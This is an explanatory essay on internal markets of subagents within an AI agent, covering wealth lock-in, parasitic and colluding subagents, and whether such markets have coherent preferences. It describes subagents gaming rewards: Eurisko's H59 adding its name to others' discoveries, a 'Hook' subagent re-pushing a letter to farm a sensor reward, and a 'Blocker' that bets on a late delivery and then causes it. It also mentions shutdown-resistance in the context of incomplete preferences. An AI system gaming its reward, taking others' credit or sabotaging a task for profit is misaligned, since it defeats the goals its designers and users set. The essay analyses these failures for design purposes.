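One remedy is to tax every subagent's wealth each day and share the proceeds equally, a rule known in machine learning as fixed share. With a tax of 1 per cent, Winter receives at least half a per cent of the total wealth every day, however badly it has done. When the wet season comes, it needs about six days to catch up instead of 100. But the tax also leaves a bad forecaster with some money when nothing changes. With two subagents, this adds at most 0.005 a day to the market's log loss, or about 5 over 1,000 days. With 1,000 subagents, each gets a much smaller payment, so recovery takes about two weeks, and the added loss can reach 0.01 a day.

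Fractional Kelly stakes work by slowing the loss of wealth. If Summer and Winter both stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, Winter still has about 0.4 per cent of the wealth after the dry season and catches up in roughly three weeks. Recovery is faster than decline because a poor subagent trades at a price set by its rival, and that price favours the poor subagent once the rival is wrong.

The disadvantage is that the price keeps following recent results, as in the simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues. With a fair coin and the weighting they found, the price would typically miss the true probability by about 7 percentage points, however long the market runs. The ordinary frequency, which a market of full Kelly bettors follows, would typically be off by half a point after 10,000 rounds. The extra error adds about 0.01 to the log loss per round.

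A designer can also give newcomers fresh endowments. If a new copy of Winter enters with 1 per cent of the wealth on the first day of the wet season, it catches up in about six days. But the designer doesn't know when that day will come or which subagent to revive, so they have to keep adding newcomers. Each newcomer that receives 1 per cent of the wealth can increase the market's total loss by as much as 0.01. A steady stream of bad newcomers adds about as much loss as the tax, although most of their money soon passes to better forecasters. Unlike the tax, endowments can bring in forecasts that no subagent in the market has made before.

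The right tax rate depends on how often the world changes. With two subagents, the guarantee for the tax is strongest when the share of wealth each receives from it every day equals the frequency with which the better forecaster changes. A tax of 1 per cent gives each subagent 0.5 per cent a day, which suits a world where the better forecaster changes about once every 200 days. A designer who doesn't know the frequency can run ten markets with different tax rates and treat each as a Kelly bettor in a larger market. The bound on a Kelly market's errors implies that the larger market's total log loss exceeds that of the best of the ten by at most ln 10, or about 2.3.

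## Parasites and rent-seekers: gaining wealth without helping

Selection can also enrich a subagent that adds nothing to the agent's reward. Its money may be created from nothing, or it may come from a reward that other subagents earned, from its trading partners, or from a reward that pays for the wrong thing. A rule that blocks one of these sources usually leaves the others open.

### The heuristic that signed other heuristics' work

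Lenat's Eurisko searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games, using rules of thumb called heuristics. It could also write new heuristics and change old ones. Every idea and heuristic had a number called Worth, up to about 1,000, and a record of who or what had created it. The journalist George Johnson describes a war game in which the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after Eurisko found how easily armour protected ships against them.

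Lenat (1983) reported in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Nobody could see why at first, but H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the code out of their reach.

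Miller and Drexler (1988) argued in *Comparative Ecology* that this remedy restricts the program too much. A heuristic's Worth determined how much processing time it received, and heuristics could assign Worth to one another without giving anything up. To stop parasites, Lenat would have had to freeze every heuristic that assigned Worth, so a large part of the program could never improve. Banning self-reward wouldn't be enough. If one heuristic consistently rates another highly, the second gains by passing some of its resources back, because this gives more influence to the heuristic that favours it.

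Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that heuristics can transfer but not create. Whoever uses a heuristic pays its running costs and a royalty to its creators. Heuristics that only reward one another then can't gain money as a group, and their running costs eventually bankrupt them. Miller and Drexler presented such points as hypotheses to test. This one was later supported by the runs in which Baum and Durdanovic let money enter without a reward.

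Conserving money would not have stopped H59 by itself. If a heuristic earns its creator a royalty of 6 coins and H59 adds its name as a co-creator, each gets 3, and the total is still 6. This is closer to theft, and preventing it requires a rule about ownership. In Miller and Drexler's scheme, creators split royalties by prior agreement, so a latecomer would need their consent. The subagents must also be unable to edit the accounts, so some code must still be protected from them, though much less than before.

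### Free-riding on a shared reward

In Holland's classifier systems, all the rules active when a reward arrives divide it equally. Suppose the robot's letter rule earns 90 coins per delivery and bids a tenth of its strength. Now add an idle rule, whose message has no effect. A sensor signal activates it at the same moment as the letter rule. It also bids a tenth of its strength, and its bid leaves the system. The table shows where the strengths settle.

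| Rules active at the reward | Total reward | Share of each | Final strength of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rule alone | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| Letter rule and one idle rule | 90 | 45 | 450 |
| Letter rule and nine idle rules | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Letter rule and one harmful rule | 60 | 30 | 300 |

The harmful rule in the last row spins the wheels during the handover and damages the letter, which costs the agent 30 coins per delivery. It still ends up as strong as the letter rule, which does the work, so the genetic algorithm is equally likely to copy either. The letter rule also passes less money back. With one idle rule present, it pays 45 coins instead of 90 to the rule that brought the robot to the door.

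A tax on activity limits the number of free riders but doesn't preserve the reward. If each active rule pays 1 coin per delivery, new idle rules can profit until 90 rules share the reward, and by then the tax takes all of it. Baum and Durdanovic describe this as a tragedy of the commons. Their argument against shared rewards follows from the payment rule and doesn't depend on an experiment.

Baum's Hayek machine blocks free riders by giving the whole reward to one owner, but it lets only one subagent act at a time. Another approach keeps several subagents active and changes what each one earns. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask which private rewards will lead learning subagents to do what is best for the whole. They point out that a designer has more freedom than a government, because the designer can choose each subagent's goal.

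For example, the designer could pay each rule the difference its presence makes. The letter rule would earn 90 coins, the idle rule nothing and the harmful rule −30. But someone has to work out what would have happened without each rule, and the payments may not add up to the reward. If a delivery needs two rules, removing either one loses the whole reward of 90 coins, so the system owes each rule 90 coins, or 180 in total.

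Subagents can also free-ride, benefiting from something without paying for it. Suppose a new map of the office costs 6 coins and would save each of five subagents 2 coins. The map is worth 10 coins in total, but no subagent will spend 6 coins to save 2, and each gains most if the others pay. Miller and Drexler considered this problem intractable within a market when no one can sell the benefit separately.

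Under a legal principle from Richard Epstein, a compulsory charge is acceptable only if everyone who pays it gets back at least as much. A charge of 1.20 coins each would meet this test, but someone has to estimate the benefits case by case. Voting on the charge is also flawed, because a program can gain votes by copying itself.

### Owners who hold out

In the Hayek machine, an owner can refuse to sell without losing any coins, which also lets it block useful work. Suppose Charger has 20 coins and owns the charged robot, and Door bids the full 8 coins that a delivery would earn. If Charger keeps bidding 20, nobody delivers the letter.

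An owner may have reason to take this risk if the buyer pays the second-highest bid. With a rival bidding 5, Door would pay Charger 5 coins. If Charger also bids 7.90, Door pays 7.90, and Charger earns 2.90 more for doing nothing extra. If Charger misjudges Door's limit and bids 8.10, the sale fails.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent at every step:

owner's wealth ← (1 − ε) × owner's wealth

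With ε at 1 per cent, Charger can no longer outbid Door after 92 steps, but an owner with 200 coins could hold out for 321 steps. The rent also falls on useful owners. A subagent with 200 coins that makes a profit of 1 coin per turn pays 2 coins in rent, so it loses 1 coin per turn overall. A charge on the owner's bid would target hold-outs more precisely, because only an owner that names a high price would pay much. The rent was suggested without being tested.

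A time limit can have a similar effect. In Hayek3's Blocks World, each problem ended without a reward when the moves ran out, so a program that bought the world and wasted the moves lost what it had paid.

Language models may also hold on to money for no strategic reason. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town of 100 language-model agents that earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. They gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to 20 agents chosen at random, and after 311 simulation pulses 96.7 per cent of the money was still unspent. Changing the underlying model altered every outcome they measured, but deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect.

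This suggests that the saving came from a tendency in the model rather than a plan. These agents were simulated townspeople, not parts of one agent, and saving cash is different from refusing to sell. But if subagents running on the same model choose their own bids, they could share such a tendency and fail to buy useful actions.

### Clones and allies that bid together

The duplicates in a cloned Vickrey society would gain by cooperating instead of competing as intended. Suppose the robot is worth 10 coins to both Door and its duplicate, and 7 to the next bidder. If both bid 10, the winner pays 10 and makes no profit. If the duplicate bids nothing, Door pays 7 and makes a profit of 3, and the two can take turns winning this way. The previous owner then receives 7 coins for a robot worth 10, the underpayment that the duplicates were meant to prevent.

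The proof by Chang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no subagent can gain by changing its bid alone. The arrangement needs no enforcement, because once the duplicate bids nothing, it can't gain by returning to the auction, where winning would cost it the full 10 coins. A shared neural network prevents the arrangement, but it also makes the copies share mistakes.

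Allies with different skills are harder to control. If four translators agreed to bid as one, they would recreate the conditions in which Gemp and colleagues' translation market collapsed, where each pair of languages had only one translator. Conserving the currency doesn't stop them, because they take real money from the subagents that sell to them. Miller and Drexler saw no simple rule against monopoly, since a program would first have to determine which subagents form an industry and which practices are anti-competitive. They suggested building markets without such protection and seeing what happens.

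Allies that only trade with each other are less dangerous. Suppose two subagents with 10 coins each keep selling the robot to each other for 5. Their joint wealth stays at 20 coins. A tax of 0.10 coins per sale would bankrupt them after 200 sales, and any outsider that values the robot at more than 5 coins can end the loop sooner by buying it.

Recent work on language models offers little direct evidence about collusion between agents. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes such collusion as a recurring concern in the literature. *Economy of Minds* includes a test with a generalist that had every tool, but this concerns a takeover by one capable subagent, not an agreement among several. Bids in that system are also fixed at entry, so subagents can't agree to lower them.

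### Selling a worthless state

A subagent can cheat a buyer even when every trade is voluntary. Suppose one subagent alters the robot's battery gauge instead of charging the battery, then sells the robot to Door for 7 coins. Door has paid for a robot that can't make the delivery. Miller and Drexler thought no general rule could prevent such fraud, because the rule would have to cover every way one program can make a promise to another. They expected buyers to become wary instead.

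They illustrated this with a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. Pairs of programs played 200 rounds, and those with higher scores had more descendants. A program that always cheats earns 1,000 points against one that always cooperates, which gets nothing. Against a program that copies its opponent's last move, the cheat earns only 204 points, while two copying programs earn 600 each. In a population that began with mostly trusting programs, the cheats came to dominate, ran out of programs to exploit and died out.

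Miller and Drexler chose the starting population to illustrate the point, and the result depends on buyers and sellers meeting repeatedly. A seller that meets each buyer only once does not risk retaliation. Buyers can check the goods before paying, but that takes computing time even when the seller is honest.

### Betting on an event and then causing it

In a market that combines bets with control, a subagent can profit from a failure it causes. Suppose a claim pays one coin if today's letter arrives late, and its price is 0.10. A subagent called Blocker buys 50 claims for 5 coins. It then bids 9 coins for the robot, outbidding Door, and parks it so that the letter arrives late. Its claims pay 50 coins. Blocker has gained 36 coins, all from other subagents, and the agent has lost a delivery worth 8. The market also treats Blocker as an excellent forecaster, because it bet on a late arrival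 when the others thought it unlikely.

A limit on bets can make this unprofitable. Blocker gains 0.90 coins per claim and has to pay more than 8 coins for control, so it would lose money if it could buy only eight claims. The same limit slows the growth of honest forecasters, and several allies could evade it by buying eight claims each.

The designer could instead forbid forecasters from bidding for control. But the subagent in charge of the robot often knows most about whether the letter will be late, and the market would lose that information. A third option is to allow only bets that pay when things go well, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's ban on short-selling a project's shares. Subagents that expect failure could then only stay out of the market, so its prices would tend to be too optimistic.

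Blocker may not need control of the robot if the robot acts on the market's forecast. Suppose the robot skips any delivery whose forecast chance of being late exceeds 50 per cent. A rich trader can then buy claims that a letter will be late until the price passes 50 per cent, and the letter will be late because the robot never sets out. Cancelling the bets on skipped deliveries removes the profit, but the forecasts for those deliveries are then never tested.

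### Exploiting a flawed reward

Eurisko also succeeded by an unintended route in one well-documented case. Lenat used it to design fleets for a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won.

Several of the advantages of Eurisko's fleet came from quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. Lenat described the discoveries as "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights". He didn't mind, because he wanted to win the tournament, but the same score would have favored the wrong designs if he had wanted to learn about naval design.

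The organizers banned repairs to damaged ships, among other rule changes. In 1982 Eurisko's fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, and its opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win, because he had reviewed the runs every 12 hours or so and removed heuristics he considered bad.

Strict ownership and conserved money would not prevent such behaviour. Suppose a sensor pays the robot 8 coins whenever a letter passes through a slot. One subagent, Hook, learns to pull the letter back out and push it through again, ten times a day. It earns 80 coins, while an honest subagent that delivers two letters earns 16, so Hook can outbid the honest one. Hook pays for the robot, cheats no other subagent and brings in more money from the environment, as Baum argues a successful newcomer should. Competition also raises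 the price of a robot standing at the slot, so the subagents that bring it there get rich too.

Wolpert and Tumer also argue that if trading raises one measure of how well a system is doing, it lowers the opposite measure, so whether money helps depends on the goal that someone outside the market has set. Miller and Drexler likewise expected selection to favour whatever meets the funder's criteria.

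The remedy has to come from whoever pays the reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention replacing a fixed reward formula with consumers who bid for the states they want. Unlike the sensor, which pays every time, a consumer can refuse to pay for the same letter twice if it notices the repeat. Someone still has to decide which consumers get money to spend.

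## Whether a market has stable, coherent preferences

An internal market can enrich the right subagents and still make choices that don't fit together. People who call a market coherent may mean any of three things:

- Nobody can make a sure profit by trading around its prices at a given moment. If a pepper sells for 3 coins and a mushroom for 2, a pepper must also trade for 1.5 mushrooms.
- Its choices fit one utility function, like those of a single agent with a consistent ranking.
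- That function stays the same when wealth moves from one subagent to another.

A logical inductor's prices become consistent in the limit, but a market can have consistent prices at every moment and still have no fixed utility function.

### How a transfer of wealth reverses a choice

In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. The figures mistakenly swap the proportions in which Alice and Bob would hold the goods, so Alice gladly sells mushrooms for 2.5 peppers each when the market price is 3. The dialogue's point still holds with other numbers.

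Given the dialogue's utility functions, Alice always spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and one third on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. Suppose they have 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them and trade until neither wants to trade any more.

| | Alice has 80% of the wealth | Bob has 80% of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's peppers and mushrooms | 88.9 and 66.7 | 33.3 and 11.1 |
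| Bob's peppers and mushrooms | 11.1 and 33.3 | 66.7 and 88.9 |
| Price of a pepper | 1.5 mushrooms | 0.67 mushrooms |
| Offer of one pepper for one mushroom | accepts | refuses |

When Bob is rich, the market prefers the opposite swap. The totals are the same in both columns, so no single utility function over the totals can explain both preferences. Yet the prices in each column are consistent, because Alice and Bob value a pepper at the same number of mushrooms.

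An outsider might profit from the reversal. While Alice is rich, he sells the market a pepper for 1.4 mushrooms. After the wealth moves to Bob, he sells it a mushroom for 1.4 peppers. He has gained 0.4 of each, and Alice and Bob have 99.6 of each left.

The outsider can't bring this about through voluntary trades alone. Alice and Bob start with an allocation in which neither can be made better off without harming the other, and each accepts only trades that do them no harm. If the totals shrank, at least one of them would be worse off and would refuse the trade. The outsider therefore needs another way to move the wealth, such as a tax, a reward or a settled bet.

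The outsider also needs the shift in wealth to surprise Alice and Bob. If Alice can wait and knows that peppers will cost only 0.67 mushrooms tomorrow, she won't pay 1.4 for one today. If wealth doesn't shift, the outsider has merely sold a pepper below the market price. The market can lose goods through the reversal, but outsiders aren't guaranteed a profit.

### When a market acts like one agent

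In economics, a representative agent is an imaginary agent whose choices match those of a whole market. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. According to the abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, each member's weight is inversely proportional to the extra utility they would get from another coin. Richer members usually gain less utility from another coin, so their preferences usually get more weight.

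With logarithmic utility, another coin is worth one divided by the member's wealth, so the Negishi weights are simply the shares of wealth. When Alice has 80 per cent, the market acts as if it maximized:

0.6 × ln(peppers) + 0.4 × ln(mushrooms)

When Bob has 80 per cent of the wealth, the 0.6 and the 0.4 swap. At any moment the market looks like a single agent, but its preferences change when wealth moves between subagents.

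The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when the distribution of wealth makes no difference to total demand. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that his condition requires everyone to spend an extra coin in the same way. Suppose Alice always buys ten peppers first and then splits her remaining money equally between peppers and mushrooms, while Bob splits all his money equally between the two. As long as Alice can still afford her ten peppers, moving a coin from her to Bob leaves total demand unchanged.

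Some internal markets meet the condition. Subagents in the cloned Vickrey society care only about coins and can bid any amount, so a transfer of coins between them wouldn't change their bids. In Hayek3 a program can't bid more than it owns, so the same transfer could change who wins.

Without such a condition, almost anything can happen. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, sets out results by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu. Only three properties of individual demand are sure to carry over to a whole economy:

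- Demand changes continuously with prices.
- The value of everything people want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell.
- Only relative prices matter.

Debreu proved that any pattern of total demand with these properties can come from some group of ordinary consumers, as long as prices stay above a minimum, which can be as small as one likes. One reason is that prices affect who is rich. If Bob owns most of the mushrooms, a higher price for them makes him richer, and he spends much of the gain on mushrooms. The economy can therefore choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which a textbook consumer never does. For a designer, who picks the subagents and their rules, the theorem shows that a market can behave this way, but not that a particular market will.

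Even a market whose choices fit one utility function may rank outcomes differently from its members. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers one of two situations, although both people it represents prefer the other. In such a case, a designer who inferred the subagents' preferences from the market's choices would be wrong about every subagent.

Jackson and Yariv require the representative to have the same kind of utility function as the members, and they find that this is very rarely possible. Suppose two equally weighted isoelastic subagents, with cautiousness η of 0.2 and 0.8, share every reward. The pair's cautiousness is 0.5 for a reward of 1 coin but only 0.24 for a reward of 100. The pair still has a utility function, so it is coherent, but it doesn't act like one large isoelastic subagent.

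### Vetoes and missing preferences

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) explains the reversals differently, treating a market as a committee in which every member has a veto. In a committee of two, one member wants pepperoni pizza and the other wants mushroom. If they have a pepperoni pizza, the first member vetoes swapping it for a mushroom one. If they have a mushroom pizza, the second vetoes the opposite swap, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has.

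Such preferences are incomplete, which is different from indifference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by adding a dollar to one option. Someone indifferent between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album would take the egg if a dollar came with it, while someone with incomplete preferences may still be unable to choose.

No series of swaps can return the committee to its starting point with less than it had, because every member must agree to each swap. Wentworth also argues the converse, that if an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, some committee whose members each hold a veto has exactly those preferences.

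A market lacks a preference between two distributions of wealth among its subagents, because they never agree simply to hand their money to one another. It therefore stays with the distribution it has. An outsider who sees only prices and total holdings, not how wealth is distributed, finds that the market's choices depend on its history.

Soares accepts that such a market is hard to exploit but objects that it passes up sure gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives an example with two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and could give Bob one. Soares expects capable members to find a way to accept both, through a side payment or a prior agreement.

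He also argues that a market may have coherent preferences over who gets what, even if it has none over the totals. Alice's gain and Bob's gain are then different outcomes, so the reversal in the table is no longer inconsistent. This describes a market among people fairly well, because each person takes home their own goods. It helps less with a robot run by an internal market, because people have to deal with what the robot does, whichever subagent profits.

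### A contract that fills the gaps

Soares persuaded Wentworth to withdraw part of his earlier argument. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John and David have to share a pizza and can each veto a swap. They rate the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

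John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

Suppose that half the time they have a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If they agree beforehand to accept either swap, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

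The deal can fail if one kind of offer is much more common. If they have mushroom only 20 per cent of the time, dropping both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery when the contract is signed. John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his with a probability of only one quarter. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the other 20 per cent of the time. Both averages rise by 0.2.

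Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a gain is available whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. If no such trio of options exists, one utility function can describe the group's choices. A group that keeps signing beneficial contracts should therefore come to act like a single utility maximizer.

They present this as a sketch rather than a full proof, and several of its assumptions matter for an internal market. The members must agree on how likely each offer is, although those who disagree might add bets to the contract. If they could learn something new after signing, the contract must say what to do in each case. They must also agree on how to divide the gains, and the bargaining may break down.

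Most internal market designs don't allow long-term contracts. In the Hayek machine, a program can buy the world as it is now, but it can't promise to accept a bad price next week in return for a good one today. Soares and Wentworth discuss a similar limit in living bodies, where organs competing for energy can't arrange side payments. The contracting argument is therefore a better guide to what subagents could gain than to how existing markets behave.

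### Whether incomplete preferences are a defect

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their reply partly because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown. If such systems had a reason to complete their preferences, the proposal would fail.

Thornley denies that any theorem gives them this reason. In the most cited theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Nothing in the theorem concerns losses or exploitation.

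Money pumps show how an agent's preferences can lead to losses. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes them as cases in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences can take an egg and a dollar, or give up that option and choose between an album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the egg and the album, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar, so it might give up the first option and then pick the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing.

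Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to do this. It can follow a rule never to choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it would take the album. Thornley shows that an agent that plans ahead, knows which trades are coming and has transitive preferences can always follow this rule without acting against a preference.

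A drawback of the rule is that the agent must remember what it has refused. As the list of refusals grows, it rules out more choices, and the agent may come to look as if its preferences were complete.

Planning can also help John and David, though their problem is a missed gain rather than a loss. If they know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, they can accept both without changing their preferences. If they don't foresee any such chance, they have no reason to sign a contract. The remaining cases are like the one above, where they get only one offer on each occasion and gain only by agreeing before they know which pizza they will have.

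Wentworth and Lorell admit it is odd that their members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that a designer, or a process such as evolution, might set the preferences beforehand. This answer suits internal markets well, because their subagents are designed and often simple. It gives the designer a reason to remove wasteful vetoes, but it doesn't show that the market would remove them by itself.

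Even a group that always plans well need not have one fixed utility function. Under Critch's theorem, it could give its members different weights for each new problem. Only an agreement that covers all its future problems would settle the weights.

### Bargains and the independence axiom

Nash bargaining gives a group complete preferences by scoring every plan, but those preferences violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you must also prefer a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial and compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually learned to do without.

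Suppose a robot works for Alice and Bob, who both get nothing if they disagree. It can repair the lift, which is worth 4 to Alice and 9 to Bob, or tidy the archive, which is worth 5 to Alice and 6 to Bob. The robot chooses the option with the higher product of the two values, so it repairs the lift (36 against 30). Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a new machine will arrive. Installing it would be worth 4 to Alice and 20 to Bob, so the robot will install it if it arrives. The robot also has to plan what to do if it doesn't.

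| Plan if the machine doesn't arrive | Alice's average | Bob's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the lift | 4.0 | 17.8 | 71.2 |
| Tidy the archive | 4.2 | 17.2 | 72.2 |

The robot now plans to tidy the archive. Bob already expects a great deal from the machine, so the bargain favours Alice in the remaining cases. The chance of a machine should not have affected the choice between the lift and the archive under the independence axiom.

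Critics call this irrational because it invites a money pump. If the machine doesn't arrive and the robot works out the bargain again, it will go back to preferring the lift. Someone who controls the robot's schedule could charge it a penny to switch. The robot would then have lost a penny to repair the lift, when it could have planned to do so for free.

Garrabrant, who rejects the axiom, replies that the robot should refuse to switch, because Bob already had his chance at the machine and the archive was Alice's share of the deal. A robot that keeps to its plan never pays the penny. But it has to take account of what might have happened, so two robots in identical situations may act differently because one of them once expected a machine.

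Another defence treats "the lift, after Bob had a good chance of the machine" as a different outcome from "the lift", so the robot obeys the axiom after all. But if every change of mind counts as a change of outcome, the axiom no longer rules out any behaviour.

Whether breaking the axiom is a fault depends on why the designer chose Nash bargaining. If the parties could walk away, a fair share of the chances may keep them in the deal. A designer whose subagents can't leave could instead give their goals fixed weights, which would satisfy the axiom from the start.

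### Keeping to a plan as wealth moves

The robot can also avoid the penny without remembering the machine. At the bargain it planned, a small gain for Alice counts about 4.1 times as much as an equal gain for Bob, because her average is that much lower. If the robot stores these weights and keeps maximizing the weighted sum, it will tidy the archive when the machine fails to arrive. It goes wrong only if it recalculates the weights, which would then favour Alice by 2.25 to 1.

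A market can store its members' weights, called Negishi weights, in their wealth. If the members can trade claims on every possible future, they settle all their deals at the start. *Aggregation notes*, from the economist John Cochrane's website, states that the weights then don't change over time. Wealth may still change a great deal as events unfold, but only in ways the members have already agreed to.

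An observer who watches such a market one day at a time may still see its goals change. Critch's agent may serve Bob today and Alice tomorrow, as weight shifts to the better predictor. But the plan as a whole has one utility function, defined over complete histories rather than single days. The shift is easier to accept among Kelly bettors because they all want money, so the movement of wealth changes the market's bets but not its goal.

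Differences in patience cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose two subagents with equal weights share every reward, and each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for one and by 0.5 for the other. If the pair can have 10 coins today or 14 tomorrow, it values the 14 at 9.8 and takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 coins in ten days and 14 in eleven, it prefers to wait for the 14, because the impatient subagent places almost no value on either reward that far ahead. But if the weights are still equal when the tenth day comes, the pair will take the 10 coins.

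Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if the members differ at all in patience, every Pareto efficient way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time, unless it follows just one member. When they asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of a group, three quarters made present-biased choices and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

To carry out its original plan, the pair would have to let the weights shift over time, so that after ten days the patient subagent would count about 350 times as much as the impatient one. A market can produce this shift by itself if the impatient subagent trades its claims on later rewards for more of the early rewards.

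This consistency lasts only while wealth moves as the subagents expected, and several remedies for wealth lock-in interfere with it. Subagents can predict a fixed tax and allow for it in today's prices. But a newcomer with a fresh endowment took no part in the earlier deals, and its money may lead the market to undo what the others had planned.
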